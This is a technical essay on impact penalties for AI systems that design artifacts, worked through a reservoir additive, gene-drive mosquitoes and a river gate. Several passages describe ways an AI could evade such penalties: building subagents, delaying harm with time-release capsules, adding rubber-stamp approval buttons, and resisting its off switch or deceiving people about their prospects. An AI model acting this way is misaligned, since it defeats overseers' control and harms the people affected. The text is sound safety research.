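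The reservoir example uses three states: algae and no additive, clear water and no additive, and clear water with additive. Without the design, the town can leave the algae alone or clear the water another way, such as getting nearby farms to use less fertiliser. It can't reach the third state, because nobody has the additive, so the reachabilities are (1, 1, 0) in that order. With the short-lived additive, all three states are possible, since the town can stop buying it. With the self-renewing additive, only the third is possible. The table uses $\gamma_r$ = 1 and starts from the end of the first summer. The forecast assumes that the town would do nothing about the algae without a design, and would top up the short-lived additive every year before the algae returned.

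| Whose actions count | Design | Algae, no additive | Clear, no additive | Clear with additive | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The town's | None | 1 | 1 | 0 | baseline |
| The town's | Short-lived | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The town's | Self-renewing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| The designer's | None | 1 | 0 | 0 | baseline |
| The designer's | Short-lived | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| The designer's | Self-renewing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

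The two additives get the same penalty when it is computed for the designer, because the same thing happens with both. The town could stop buying the short-lived additive, but that doesn't change the penalty as long as the town is forecast to keep buying it. When the penalty is computed for the town, it is 0 for the short-lived additive and 2/3 for the other. So to count lost options, the maximum has to be taken over the policies of the people who live with the artifact.

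An AI that still takes requests can produce the opposite error. Suppose it could also design something that removes the self-renewing additive. The AI could then still reach every state, so its penalty would be 0, but the town could go back only if the AI were available, willing to help and right about the remedy. A penalty on the AI's own lost options therefore restrains it less as it gets better at designing remedies. Naiff and Goel describe the general problem, concluding that building a subagent doesn't evade a measure that counts only losses, but that a sufficiently powerful agent can take drastic actions and still keep all its own options open.

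The town's penalty also depends on the baseline. If a rival would have released the self-renewing additive anyway, the baseline reachabilities are (0, 0, 1). The penalty for issuing the same design then falls from 2/3 to 0, even though the recipe and the lake are the same in both cases.

### Possible in principle

The penalty of 2/3 can be compared only with penalties for designs scored against the same list of states. Splitting "clear, no additive" into ten grades of clearness would give twelve states. The self-renewing additive would lose eleven of them, so its penalty would be 11/12.

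Setting $\gamma_r$ to 1 also treats anything possible in principle as fully available. Suppose the town could remove the self-renewing additive by draining and flushing the reservoir for 20 years. The undiscounted penalty would then be 0, the same as for the additive that disappears by itself within a season. With $\gamma_r$ = 0.9 per year, and five years needed to clear the water by cutting fertiliser, the penalties are about 0.05 for the short-lived additive and 0.47 for the self-renewing one. These penalties are more sensible, but they account only for time. Krakovna and colleagues note that reachability leaves out the cost of a route, so an exit that would bankrupt the water company counts the same as a free one that takes equally long.

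Permanent artifacts bring back the fault that relative reachability was meant to fix. If the description also records whether there are fish, each of the three states splits into one with fish and one without. Without the design, the town can reach the four states that contain no additive. A self-renewing additive puts all four out of reach whether it is harmless to fish or kills every one, so both kinds score 4/6. States that contain the additive weren't reachable in the baseline, so losing one of them adds no penalty, however bad the loss. Broken vases don't have this problem, because an agent could have broken them in the baseline too.

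One remedy is to leave the artifact out of the description and list only the conditions people care about. If the water can be clear or green, with or without fish, there are four states. The harmless additive makes the two green states unreachable and scores 1/2. The one that kills the fish makes three states unreachable and scores 3/4. The harmful additive now gets the larger penalty, but an additive counts only through effects that somebody thought to list, and impact penalties were supposed to make such lists unnecessary.

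### Other people's prospects

*Be Considerate* is the closest published work to a penalty computed for other people. Alamdari and colleagues divide time into two stages. First the AI agent acts alone until it finishes. Then others act, each following a way of behaving that they have already learned. When the agent finishes in state *s′*, it receives an extra reward

$$\alpha\sum_{V}P(V)\,V(s')$$

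where *V* is a value function, giving the total reward that somebody else can expect from state *s′* onwards, and *P*(*V*) is the probability that this value function is the right one. The caring coefficient α does the work that λ does in an impact penalty. The agent needn't know how many others there are or what they want, as long as it has a reasonable spread of possibilities.

Alamdari and colleagues list the two-stage picture as a limitation, because real agents seldom take turns. It fits a designer unusually well, since the designer finishes before anybody lives with the result. But it leaves out artifacts that keep acting during the second stage.

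One test of the idea used a grid world where agents built boxes from wood in a locked factory with only one key. In one experiment, two agents shared the world, and the second followed a fixed routine. When α, the weight the first agent gave to the second's score, was below about 0.011, the first agent left with the key. It scored −24, and the second agent, unable to build anything, scored −123. Above that threshold, the first agent returned the key on its way out, and the scores were −25 and −33. Returning the key lowered the first agent's score by one point and raised the second's by ninety, so even a small α was enough to prevent nearly all the harm. With α above 1, the first agent waited for the second to go first, which reversed the scores to −33 and −25 but did not improve the total.

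The result also depends on how the agent combines different people's prospects. Alamdari and colleagues describe agents that start in different places and each want to play with a doll. If the first agent considers the average prospect, it leaves the doll near most of the others. If it considers only the worst-off agent, it minimises the longest walk. If it counts only losses compared with the starting state, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would leave one of them worse off. This last version is the closest to an impact penalty, but it has the faults of the starting-state baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise inaction baseline for a similar penalty on negative changes.

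Value functions describe how well people will do at what they want, which isn't quite the same as what they can still do. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) restates a version that is closer to reachability. Each skill that other people have comes with a set of states from which they can begin it, and the agent's bonus is the probability that the next person to try a skill can begin it. If all skills are equally likely to be tried, the bonus is proportional to the number that people can still begin. For the reservoir, the list of skills might include fishing, swimming, watering crops and supplying drinking water free of the additive. Somebody still has to supply the list and the probabilities, and the 2021 paper by Alamdari and colleagues leaves open how to obtain them realistically.

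Heitzig and Potham replace the assumption that people act perfectly with a model of how people with a given goal actually behave, including their mistakes and the social norms they follow. The maximum in the reachability formula assumes the town would follow the best possible plan for removing an additive, even if no town would ever find that plan. For a person *h* and a goal *g*, the capability $C_h^g$ is the discounted probability that *h* attains *g*, if *g* is what *h* wants. Without that condition, a forecast of the town's behaviour would reproduce the designer's rows of the table, because the town is happy with its clear water. The conditional forecast gives the chance that the town would get rid of the additive if it wanted to.

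They then combine a person's capabilities into a single quantity of power:

$$I_h=\log_2\sum_g \bigl(C_h^{g}\bigr)^{2}$$

The exponent of 2, which they argue is a natural choice, gives more credit for one goal that can be attained for certain than for two that can each be attained with a 50% chance. Someone who can attain any one of *k* goals for certain has log₂ *k* bits of power. If each reservoir state is a goal and delays are negligible, the town has 1 bit with no design, 1.58 bits with the short-lived additive and 0 bits with the self-renewing one. The ranking matches that of relative reachability, except that the short-lived additive now gets credit for the option it adds.

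Counting options this way has a weakness that Krakovna and colleagues had noticed in empowerment, an older measure that also summarises how much an agent can control. An agent that replaced the sushi on the conveyor belt with a vase might leave empowerment unchanged, because it would swap one set of options for another of equal size. Similarly, a design for the reservoir that let the town choose between algae and treated water, but never again clear water without the additive, would leave it with two options out of three, as before. The town's power would still be 1 bit, whereas relative reachability would give a penalty of 1/3. Comparing state by state therefore seems better for judging artifacts, perhaps with Heitzig and Potham's capabilities in place of the perfect-play reachabilities. Their paper is theoretical, and they leave the empirical tests to a companion paper.

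The town also consists of separate agents. The water company, not the angler who wants untreated water, decides whether to buy more additive. If the angler can't influence the company, her policies make no difference to the lake, and she is in the same position as the designer in the table. The penalty calculated for her is then 1/3 for both additives, although the penalty calculated for the company is zero for the short-lived one. Treating the town as one agent assumes that the angler could persuade her neighbours. Heitzig and Potham calculate power for each person separately and combine the results so that the least powerful count most, which at least prevents the company's freedom from hiding the angler's lack of it.

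### Mosquitoes that disappear and mosquitoes that spread

Real designs also come in short-lived and self-renewing versions. Malaria caused 282 million cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024, according to World Health Organization figures in UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves*. Two kinds of genetically modified mosquito could reduce those numbers, but they differ in whether people can stop the intervention once it has begun. People designed both kinds, though the comparison would be the same whoever had designed them.

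Self-limiting modified mosquitoes are already in use. NDTV's *Did You Know Genetically Altered Mosquitoes Can Help Fight Malaria?* reports that in 2025 and early 2026 a programme by the biotechnology company Oxitec released millions of modified males in Djibouti to target *Anopheles stephensi*, an invasive species that carries malaria in cities. Only female mosquitoes bite, and the modified males' daughters die before adulthood. According to the same article, earlier trials of similar technology against the mosquito that spreads dengue and Zika cut populations by more than 95 per cent.

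The self-sustaining kind uses a gene drive, which raises the share of offspring that inherit a genetic change from about half to nearly all. Target Malaria, a non-profit research consortium, is studying a version in which the change leaves females unable to produce eggs, so the population shrinks as the change spreads. News Ghana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations* describes a study in which such a drive controlled mosquitoes in large laboratory cages over the course of a year. A second drive, reported in December 2025, also produced a large excess of males and eliminated caged populations of *Anopheles gambiae*.

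A rough calculation from the inheritance rates shows that once releases stop, the self-limiting gene dwindles while the drive spreads. Suppose half of all males in an area carry one copy of the self-limiting gene. Each passes it to about half of his offspring, and the daughters who inherit it die, so the share of males carrying it halves in every generation. After ten generations it is about 0.05 per cent. Now suppose that 1 per cent of mosquitoes carry an idealised drive that every carrier passes to all of its offspring. A mosquito then lacks the drive only if both parents lacked it, so the share without it is squared in each generation. Carriers make up 72 per cent of the population after seven generations and 99.4 per cent after nine. A serious forecast would also include the lost fertility, which would slow the drive, as well as any resistance and the distances mosquitoes have to fly.

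The three reservoir states correspond closely to three mosquito states: many unmodified mosquitoes, few mosquitoes and no modified gene, and few mosquitoes with the modified gene present. Without either design, people can have the first state, or work towards the second by using insecticides and treating the places where larvae grow. The self-limiting release makes the third state possible and permanently rules out none of the three, so its penalty is 0. If the drive reaches every population from which mosquitoes could return, people can no longer reach the first two states, and the penalty is 2/3.

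Whether people can go back depends mostly on whether unmodified mosquitoes survive elsewhere. A gene drive that wipes out a population disappears with its last carriers, so unmodified mosquitoes can then fly back in, or people can bring them back, which removes much of the penalty. The cage results can't show whether this would work, because a cage has no neighbouring population. UA.News reports that nobody has released a gene-drive mosquito into the wild, so there is no field evidence either. Target Malaria hopes to begin field trials by 2030.

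The 2/3 penalty also counts the loss of a state that hardly anybody wants, "many unmodified mosquitoes". Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting each state by how much people value being able to reach it. If that state gets no weight and the other two get equal weights, the drive's penalty falls to 1/2, all of it for losing the option of having few mosquitoes and no modified gene. People disagree about whether the abundant state deserves no weight. Federica Bernardini, a researcher at Imperial College London, told News Ghana that environmental studies suggest these mosquitoes are not keystone species in food chains. Ali Tapsoba, who represents a coalition in Burkina Faso that monitors biotechnology, wants a moratorium on the research because he thinks that fewer mosquitoes could have unpredictable effects on the environment.

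Mosquitoes cross borders, so a country whose neighbour released a gene drive could be in the angler's position. Burkina Faso suspended Target Malaria's work in August 2025 and later ended the project, citing biosafety risks, limited impact and scientific sovereignty. That decision governs research inside Burkina Faso but would not keep out a gene drive that arrived from elsewhere.

International rules are still being developed. The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, the main global treaty for protecting nature, set up an expert group on synthetic biology in 2014. Down To Earth's *Amid concurrence and disagreement over various issues, SBSTTA28 ends in Nairobi* (2026) reports that a second group examined gene drives and other risks in 2019, but governments disagreed about how strictly to control them. In October 2026, the parties' conference in Yerevan adopted decisions on synthetic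 biology and on risk assessment for living modified organisms, according to Down To Earth's *Yerevan Pathway*. News Ghana's *IUCN Adopts Science-Based Policy on Synthetic Biology for Conservation* (2025) reports that the International Union for Conservation of Nature had adopted a policy on synthetic biology in conservation a year earlier and rejected a moratorium.

In May 2026 about 50 experts from 15 African countries met in Accra to discuss how to regulate such organisms. According to UA.News, Ifedayo Adetifa, who used to head Nigeria's disease control agency, argues that countries should assess the evidence themselves, own the data and keep the final decision. He also asks who would be liable for harm and whether anyone could stop a release. A government can stop a release of self-limiting mosquitoes after it has begun by ordering no more of them. Stopping releases changes very little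 once a gene drive has established itself, so a neighbouring country has to consent before the first release.

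## Should new abilities count as impact as well as lost ones?

Relative reachability gives the self-limiting mosquitoes a penalty of 0 because it ignores gains. Releasing them lets a health ministry do something it couldn't do before, and attainable utility preservation (AUP) would penalise that gain too. Turner and colleagues had a good reason for counting gains when they devised AUP for agents, but that reason applies only partly to a designer, because a designer mostly gives new abilities to people and other machines.

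### The formula and its absolute value

AUP uses a set of auxiliary goals that the agent doesn't pursue. For each goal *i*, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the discounted reward the agent could collect if it took action *a* in state *s* and from then on pursued that goal as well as possible. If ∅ stands for doing nothing and *R* for the task reward, the agent's total reward is

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\bigl|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

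The numerator adds up the absolute changes in the agent's prospects, so losses and gains count alike. The denominator is the agent's total prospects if it does nothing, and dividing by it keeps the penalty from depending on the arbitrary scale of the auxiliary rewards. Suppose an agent that waits could still collect 10 points on one goal and 30 on another, and an action would change these to 5 and 35. The numerator is 10 and the denominator is 40, so the penalty before weighting is 0.25, even though the agent's total prospects are still 40.

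The scaling also limits how large λ can usefully be. If an episode ends when the agent completes its task, the agent can achieve no auxiliary goal afterwards, so the numerator equals the denominator and the penalty is λ. A task worth 1 point then earns 1 − λ, so the agent never finishes it if λ is above 1.

Turner and colleagues argue that people have to remain able to correct an agent. This is a reason to penalise gains in ability, even though nobody minds if an agent becomes better able to do what people really want. Suppose the agent predicts that its engineers will switch it off unless it acts. Once off, it can't achieve anything, so hiding somewhere in the factory improves its prospects for every goal. A penalty on losses alone would be zero for hiding, whereas AUP's would be large. AUP also discourages an agent from gathering power, since collecting money or machines improves its prospects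 for most goals.

The formula as written can nearly miss this, because it compares acting with waiting for only one step. Suppose the only auxiliary goal pays 1 point for every step on which the agent is running, and the agent has two steps in which to disable its off switch. With γ = 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250 points. Waiting one step and then disabling it is worth 249, so the numerator is only 1. With an inaction rollout, an agent that waits keeps waiting until it shuts down, so the difference is the full 250.

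### Tests in grid worlds and in SafeLife

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small worlds, each with one side effect to avoid: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a pacing person, disabling the agent's off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to a person. The agent spent 6,000 practice episodes learning how attainable 30 randomly generated goals were. Most versions of the agent then planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. The table shows where each version achieved the best possible outcome.

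| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with rollouts | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AUP, losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| AUP, inaction baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| AUP without a world model | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
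| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |

Dropping the absolute value changed the result of only one test, the off switch. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it used their baseline and counted gains. So the experimental evidence for counting gains comes only from an agent that resists being switched off. A designer that has already stopped acting has no reason to resist, although its artifact may be hard to switch off.

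*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger test, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. Its creators, Wainwright and Eckersley, thought AUP and relative reachability needed more research before anyone could apply them to such large, changing worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. The agent earned points for creating grey cells or removing red ones. The task reward ignored green patterns, but a hidden score rose when the agent disturbed them.

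The agent had a single auxiliary reward, which nobody chose by hand. A neural network learned to compress what the agent saw during 100,000 random steps into one number, and that number served as the reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could pursue this reward, then trained on the task with the AUP penalty. The table compares this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

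| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | AUP's task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | 28% | higher |
| Remove cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Create cells, more green patterns | 63% | lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% of the unpenalised agent's |

In the three tasks without randomly appearing cells, a cruder penalty on every changed cell limited side effects about as well as AUP or better, but it earned less reward, and in the fourth task it usually earned none. The main comparison used the same worlds for training and evaluation, and in further tests side effects tended to increase as the number of training worlds grew. Raising the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and still higher values stopped it from moving. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner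 (2022) presents AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact and says he has no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

More recently, Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted the penalty to agents built on language models. They replace the agent's prospects with scores from a panel of overseers, such as smaller models, and add up how far each score differs from the score for a cautious default action. They also adjust λ during use:

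$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the harm observed after step *t*, α is the rate of harm the user will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. On a modified set of programming tasks, weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent with hostile aims. In a set of text games, the method reduced ethical violations while preserving reward. In both settings, the violation rates closely matched the chosen targets.

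A panel could score a design document directly, without considering what the designer can do. But the penalty would still use the absolute value of the difference, so an overseer who rates a design far better than no design would increase its penalty. Adjusting λ also relies on harm showing up soon. If an AI issued one design a week and the harm took ten years to appear, it would have issued 520 designs before λ first responded. Overman and Bayati guarantee the target rate by assuming that enough caution eventually eliminates harmful actions, but refusing the next request doesn't prevent harm from artifacts already in use.

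### A penalty for being useful

If each of the reservoir's three states is an auxiliary goal, a penalty that counts gains as well as losses can be calculated from changes in the town's ability to reach each state. The short-lived additive lets the town reach one more state, while the self-renewing one adds the same state and removes the other two. Averaged over the three goals, the penalty is 1/3 for the short-lived additive and 1 for the self-renewing one. AUP's own scaling divides by the town's total prospects without a design, which gives 1/2 and 3/2.

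The ranking is right, but the short-lived additive's whole penalty comes from the ability the company asked for. A design that gave the town nothing and made clear, untreated water impossible would also score 1/3. If two designs clear the water equally well, AUP gives a lower penalty to the one that lets people do less. For example, if one goal were to make the additive locally, a recipe that the company's staff could mix would get a higher penalty than one that only a distant supplier could make.

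Calculating AUP for the designer can produce the opposite error. Suppose the designer's auxiliary goals concern only what it observes, such as the text of its conversations. If it would observe the same things after handing over a recipe as after handing over a blank page, it can achieve those goals equally well either way, and the penalty is zero. SafeLife's auxiliary goal was of this kind, because the network computed it from the 25-by-25 window of cells around the agent. That was adequate because the agent disturbed patterns by acting near them, but a designer's effects happen where it can't observe them.

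Goals about the outside world don't necessarily help. In the discussion under Vika's post, Turner said that AUP would not register vases broken on the other side of the planet, because they never affect the agent's best prospects. Discounting has a similar effect even if the agent could travel there, since with γ = 0.996 a reward a thousand steps away is worth about 2 per cent of the same reward now. Turner added that he mainly wanted impact measures to stop catastrophic power-seeking, and that he thought penalising side effects was hopeless without that, at least for a superhuman agent.

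Random goals may also work less well for a town than they did in a grid. Turner and colleagues attribute the success of random goals to correlation, since an action that damages the agent's prospects for one goal usually damages them for many others. People's uses for a reservoir may be less correlated. If an effect matters to only one in a hundred of the things people might want from the water, there is about a 74 per cent chance that it matters to none of 30 goals picked at random from that list.

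### Giving the ability to a subagent

In 2020 Stuart Armstrong worked out which penalties an agent can escape by building a subagent. His agent resembles a designer because it makes something, releases it and then does nothing.

Armstrong argues in *Stepwise inaction and non indexical impact measures* that, with the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent escapes every penalty once it has released the subagent. From then on it does nothing, like a designer after the hand-over, so its actions match the baseline. If the agent uses inaction rollouts, they in effect compare the release with a world in which the agent does nothing at that moment or afterwards, and the results for the inaction baseline apply.

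Under the inaction baseline, the result depends on whether the measure counts losses or gains. Write *B* for how well the agent could achieve an auxiliary goal in the baseline, $V_A$ for how well it could do so after building the subagent, and $V_{AS}$ for how well both could do so if they both tried. Two that both try can always do at least as well as one, so $V_{AS}\ge V_A$. For a measure of losses, this means

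$$\max\{0,\,B-V_{AS}\}\;\le\;\max\{0,\,B-V_A\}$$

Keeping the agent's measured loss small therefore keeps the pair's loss small as well. For a measure of gains, the inequality is reversed:

$$\max\{0,\,V_{AS}-B\}\;\ge\;\max\{0,\,V_A-B\}$$

The pair may now gain far more than the penalty measures. If *B* and $V_A$ are both 0.5 for a goal and $V_{AS}$ is 1, AUP's numerator for that goal is zero even though the pair's ability has doubled.

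In Armstrong's example, the auxiliary goal is to press a red button. The penalty stops the agent from learning to teleport, because teleporting would let it reach the button sooner. But a subagent can learn to teleport as long as it never presses the button, so the penalty restricts the subagent's actions rather than its abilities. This is a bigger problem for AUP than for relative reachability, because AUP is meant to keep an agent's power low, while relative reachability is meant to keep its options open, and a subagent seldom reduces those options.

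The escape works only if the agent gives up control of the subagent. If the agent could order the subagent to press the button, giving that order would be one of the agent's possible actions, and $V_A$ would rise. The agent also has to build the subagent without incurring a large penalty, and program it to keep the agent's own prospects close to the baseline. Naiff and Goel consider these restrictions too loose to prevent an agent from gaining power.

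A designer meets them without trying. It has no control over the artifact after handing it over, it incurs almost no penalty for producing a document, and an additive in a distant reservoir doesn't change its own prospects.

One commenter on Armstrong's post thought that better auxiliary goals would solve much of the problem. If the reward came whenever anyone pressed the button, a rollout would include the subagent's presses, and the agent would be penalized for building it. A catch-all goal could be to reach any state except the one before the subagent existed. Another commenter replied that building the subagent might still bring a smaller penalty than any other useful action, because the agent would be penalized only once. For artifacts, the catch-all goal also fails to distinguish between the two additives, which would receive the same penalty because issuing any design leaves the earlier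 state.

### Facts about the world

The subagent problem disappears if the measure doesn't depend on the agent's abilities. A non-indexical measure compares facts about the world, such as the number of fish in the reservoir, with the same facts in the baseline. Armstrong concludes that under the inaction baseline, such a measure gives the same penalty whether the agent or its subagent caused the change. An artifact's effects should count in the same way if the forecast includes them.

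In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, Turner opposes measuring impact by physical change. He argues that an event can matter only if something changes physically, but that many physical changes don't matter, and that people care about changes in how well they can get what they want. He gives examples of events that barely change any objects but matter a great deal to someone, such as losing her keys or being locked in a room. A lock whose design traps people inside would likewise change few physical facts about a building.

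A reader objected that measuring people's prospects instead would require an AI to understand human values in detail, while comparing physical states seems easier. The discussion also raised the risk of deception. If a driver is about to realise that she is heading for a cliff, an AI that protects her own estimate of her prospects has a reason to distract her. Similarly, a label designed to reassure the anglers would keep their estimates high after an additive had killed the fish. The measure therefore has to be based on what people can actually do, even when they are wrong about it.

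Measuring facts and measuring abilities also give different results when an artifact has powers that nobody has used yet. A program that could empty the reservoir on command, but is never expected to, doesn't change the forecast of fish and water, so a non-indexical measure based on that forecast gives it no penalty. Adding "can anybody empty the reservoir by computer?" to the list of facts would fix this case, but it would also bring abilities back into the measure.

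### Losses for people, gains for machines

AUP counts losses to protect what people may want later, and it counts gains to keep machines correctable. One could therefore separate the two and apply each where it belongs:

$$D=\frac1M\sum_z\max\{0,\,C_0(z)-C(z)\}\;+\;\frac1K\sum_g\max\{0,\,Q(g)-Q_0(g)\}$$

The first sum is relative reachability calculated for people, where *C* is their ability to reach a state with the artifact and $C_0$ is their ability without it. The second measures how much the artifact improves machines' ability to achieve each of *K* goals without a person's decision, where $Q_0$ is their ability without the artifact. This mixed rule is built from the published measures, and no experimental evidence supports it.

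Neither additive can choose what to do, so the machines' part is zero for both. The short-lived additive scores 0 and the self-renewing one 2/3, the same scores as under relative reachability. The company no longer incurs a penalty for getting the result it requested.

The part of the mixed rule that covers machines matters if the AI designs a system to add the short-lived additive automatically. A timer could only open the dosing valve. A general controller could also drain the reservoir, spend the company's money and lock out its staff, although everyone expects it only to dose the water. If those are the four goals, machines gain one ability with the timer and four with the controller, so the penalties are 1/4 and 1. A measure of people's losses based on the expected behaviour would give both designs a penalty of 0. The mixed rule gives the timer the lower penalty, which seems right when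 both designs do the job equally well.

But the rule relies on a clear line between machines and people. If the controller needs an engineer to approve each action, its abilities count as the engineer's, and the penalty for machines falls to zero. That is reasonable if she checks each request carefully, but not if she approves hundreds a day without reading them. A designer that optimised this score would have a reason to add an approval button even if nobody checked the requests properly.

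Small gains can also add up. Turner's thesis opens with a future in which thousands of narrow AI systems compete for people's money and attention and are almost impossible to remove. He calls the details implausibly specific, but people could lose control this way without any one system gaining much ability. A penalty on each design's gain would reflect the total only if the baseline were a world without any of the designs.

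### A gate on the river

The mixed rule has more trouble with tools that give some people power over others. Suppose the water company asks for a way to hold back water during droughts, and the AI designs a gate that lets the town stop the river below the dam. The gate moves only when the town's staff operate it, so the new ability belongs to people and adds no penalty. The rule counts only the losses that the forecast predicts for the farmers downstream. If the forecast probability that the town will close the gate when the farmers need water is *q*, their ability to water their fields falls from 1 to 1 − *q*. The loss on that goal is 0.1 when *q* = 0.1 and zero when *q* = 0.

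Even then, the farmers' position has changed, because they now depend on the town's goodwill. AUP calculated for the town would count the gate as a gain, which is an argument for counting people's gains after all. But it would count the power to stop the river in the same way as the power to clear the town's own water.

In the discussion under Vika's post, Koen Holtman, who has worked on keeping AI agents open to correction, argued that power-seeking becomes catastrophic mainly when at least two parties with different goals share an environment. He wanted models that describe how much power each party has, including control over the others. Turner answered that a minimal design shouldn't need this, since it would be enough for the AI not to gain much power for itself. That may be enough for an agent, but limiting the designer's own power would not account for the control of the river that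 the gate gives the town.

One could instead measure what the farmers can be sure of achieving no matter what the town does. Their ability to water the fields then falls from 1 to 0 as soon as the gate is in place. But if the town could already divert the river with diggers, this ability was 0 in the baseline too, and the gate adds no penalty even though it makes stopping the river far quicker and cheaper. The measure would have to include how much time and money the town needs to act, which reachability leaves out.

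A penalty could instead count a person's gain only to the extent that using it would reduce what others can do. Clearing the water takes something from the angler if she prefers it untreated, while stopping the river may leave the farmers without crops, so the gate would score worse than the short-lived additive. But a padlock also reduces what burglars can do. Naiff and Goel suggest combining different people's views cautiously, by treating an act as high-impact if it is high-impact for anybody. Under that rule, the burglars' loss would determine the penalty for every padlock. People could agree exactly on how much burglars lose and still judge, based on their values, that the loss shouldn't count.

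If the farmers' water does count, we must still decide whether the town's benefit may outweigh it. An impact penalty allows this whenever the task score is high enough. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) instead requires that an action first be acceptable in terms of harm to those the AI system affects, and uses other objectives only to choose among the acceptable actions. For the reservoir, that would rule out a gate that can stop the river completely but permit one with a fixed opening that always lets through the flow the farms need.

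## How far into the future can an artifact's effects be counted?

Every penalty discussed so far depends on a forecast of what the artifact does after the hand-over. Someone has to decide how far ahead to forecast and how much weight to give the later years. These choices can move the same design's score from almost zero to nearly the maximum.

### A vase on a conveyor belt

An agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt incurs no penalty while the vase is whole. With the stepwise baseline, it also incurs none after the vase falls off the end and breaks, because by then the vase is broken in the baseline too, as Krakovna and colleagues point out.

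Inaction rollouts detect the delayed effect by simulating two futures in which the agent takes no further action. One starts just after the agent has put the vase on the belt, and the other starts from the baseline state, in which the agent left the vase alone. The vase breaks in the first future and survives in the second, and the program penalizes the agent for that difference as soon as the agent sets the vase down.

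Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single future moment. This is simple to compute, but it misses anything that happens later and, with an artifact, can also miss what happened earlier. Suppose the comparison checks the reservoir only in year ten. An additive that kills the fish but lets them recover by year nine gets the same score as one that never harms them, and so does an additive that starts killing them in year eleven.

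Krakovna and colleagues instead take a weighted average over all future moments:

$$RV_x(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\,V_x(s_k)$$

Here $s_k$ is the state *k* steps into the rollout, and $V_x$ measures a property of that state, such as how easily the agent could reach state *x* from it. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1, and the penalty compares the resulting average for the two rollouts.

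Lindner and colleagues object that an inaction rollout interrupts an agent halfway through what it is doing, because the simulated agent never acts again. An agent that has just jumped, for example, can't plan its landing. They suggest simulating what the agent would really do next. The objection doesn't apply to a designer that has stopped acting, because it really will do nothing next. Its inaction rollout forecasts the actual future, including what people do with the artifact. The objection does apply if the artifact relies on the same AI for upkeep. If the AI is going to patch a program every month, a rollout without patches would predict break-ins that will never happen.

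### Harm that starts late

If a harm of constant size begins at step *n* and never ends, its share of the full penalty is

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=n}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}=\gamma^{n}$$

This follows directly from Krakovna and colleagues' weights. The table gives the share for three discount factors.

| Discount factor γ | Harm from step 10 on | Harm from step 30 on | Harm from step 100 on |
|---|---|---|---|
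| 0.99 | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 4% | 0.003% |

With yearly steps and a discount factor of 0.90, the designer's penalty for killing the fish for good in 30 years' time is 4 per cent of the penalty for killing them now. An AI that minimises this penalty therefore has a reason to postpone harm. If its additive leaves a toxic residue, the AI could seal the residue in capsules that dissolve after 30 years instead of 5. The same fish would die, but the penalty would be 93 per cent lower.

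How much the factor discounts later harms also depends on the length of a time step. A permanent harm that starts after a year keeps 99 per cent of its weight if the factor is 0.99 per year, but only 2.6 per cent if it is 0.99 per day.

Moving γ closer to 1 gives late harms more weight but early harms less, because the weights always add up to 1. Suppose an additive kills the fish for 30 years, and they then recover. The additive gets 96 per cent of the full penalty when γ is 0.90, 26 per cent at 0.99 and only 3 per cent at 0.999. One could drop the factor 1 − γ and add up the harm over a fixed period, say a hundred years, but then a harm that starts in year 101 adds nothing to the penalty. Naiff and Goel list the difficulty of making this window long enough among the main problems with rollouts.

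Measures of lost options are harder to evade by delaying harm. The self-renewing additive removes the option of an untreated reservoir as soon as it establishes itself, so that loss counts from the first year even if no fish dies until the fortieth. The capsules would still evade these measures, because the town could in principle dig them up before they dissolve. But the town can't use that option if nobody knows the capsules are there, which is another reason to estimate what people would actually manage to do, as Heitzig and Potham propose.

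### The breakfast and the orbit

Looking further ahead also brings in effects that nobody wants to count. Naiff and Goel cite an AI that works out that its actions have left the Earth slightly unbalanced, enough to shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing every human would be a trivial change compared with the mass this displaces. Discounting does solve this problem, because even with a discount factor of 0.999999 per year, an effect a billion years away has practically no weight.

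But small causes can have large effects much sooner. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. He gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. They argue that the choice of breakfast shouldn't count as high impact, since many minor things could have swung the election. Naiff and Goel add that lifting a finger may change the weather enough to delay a conception by a few seconds, so that a different person is born.

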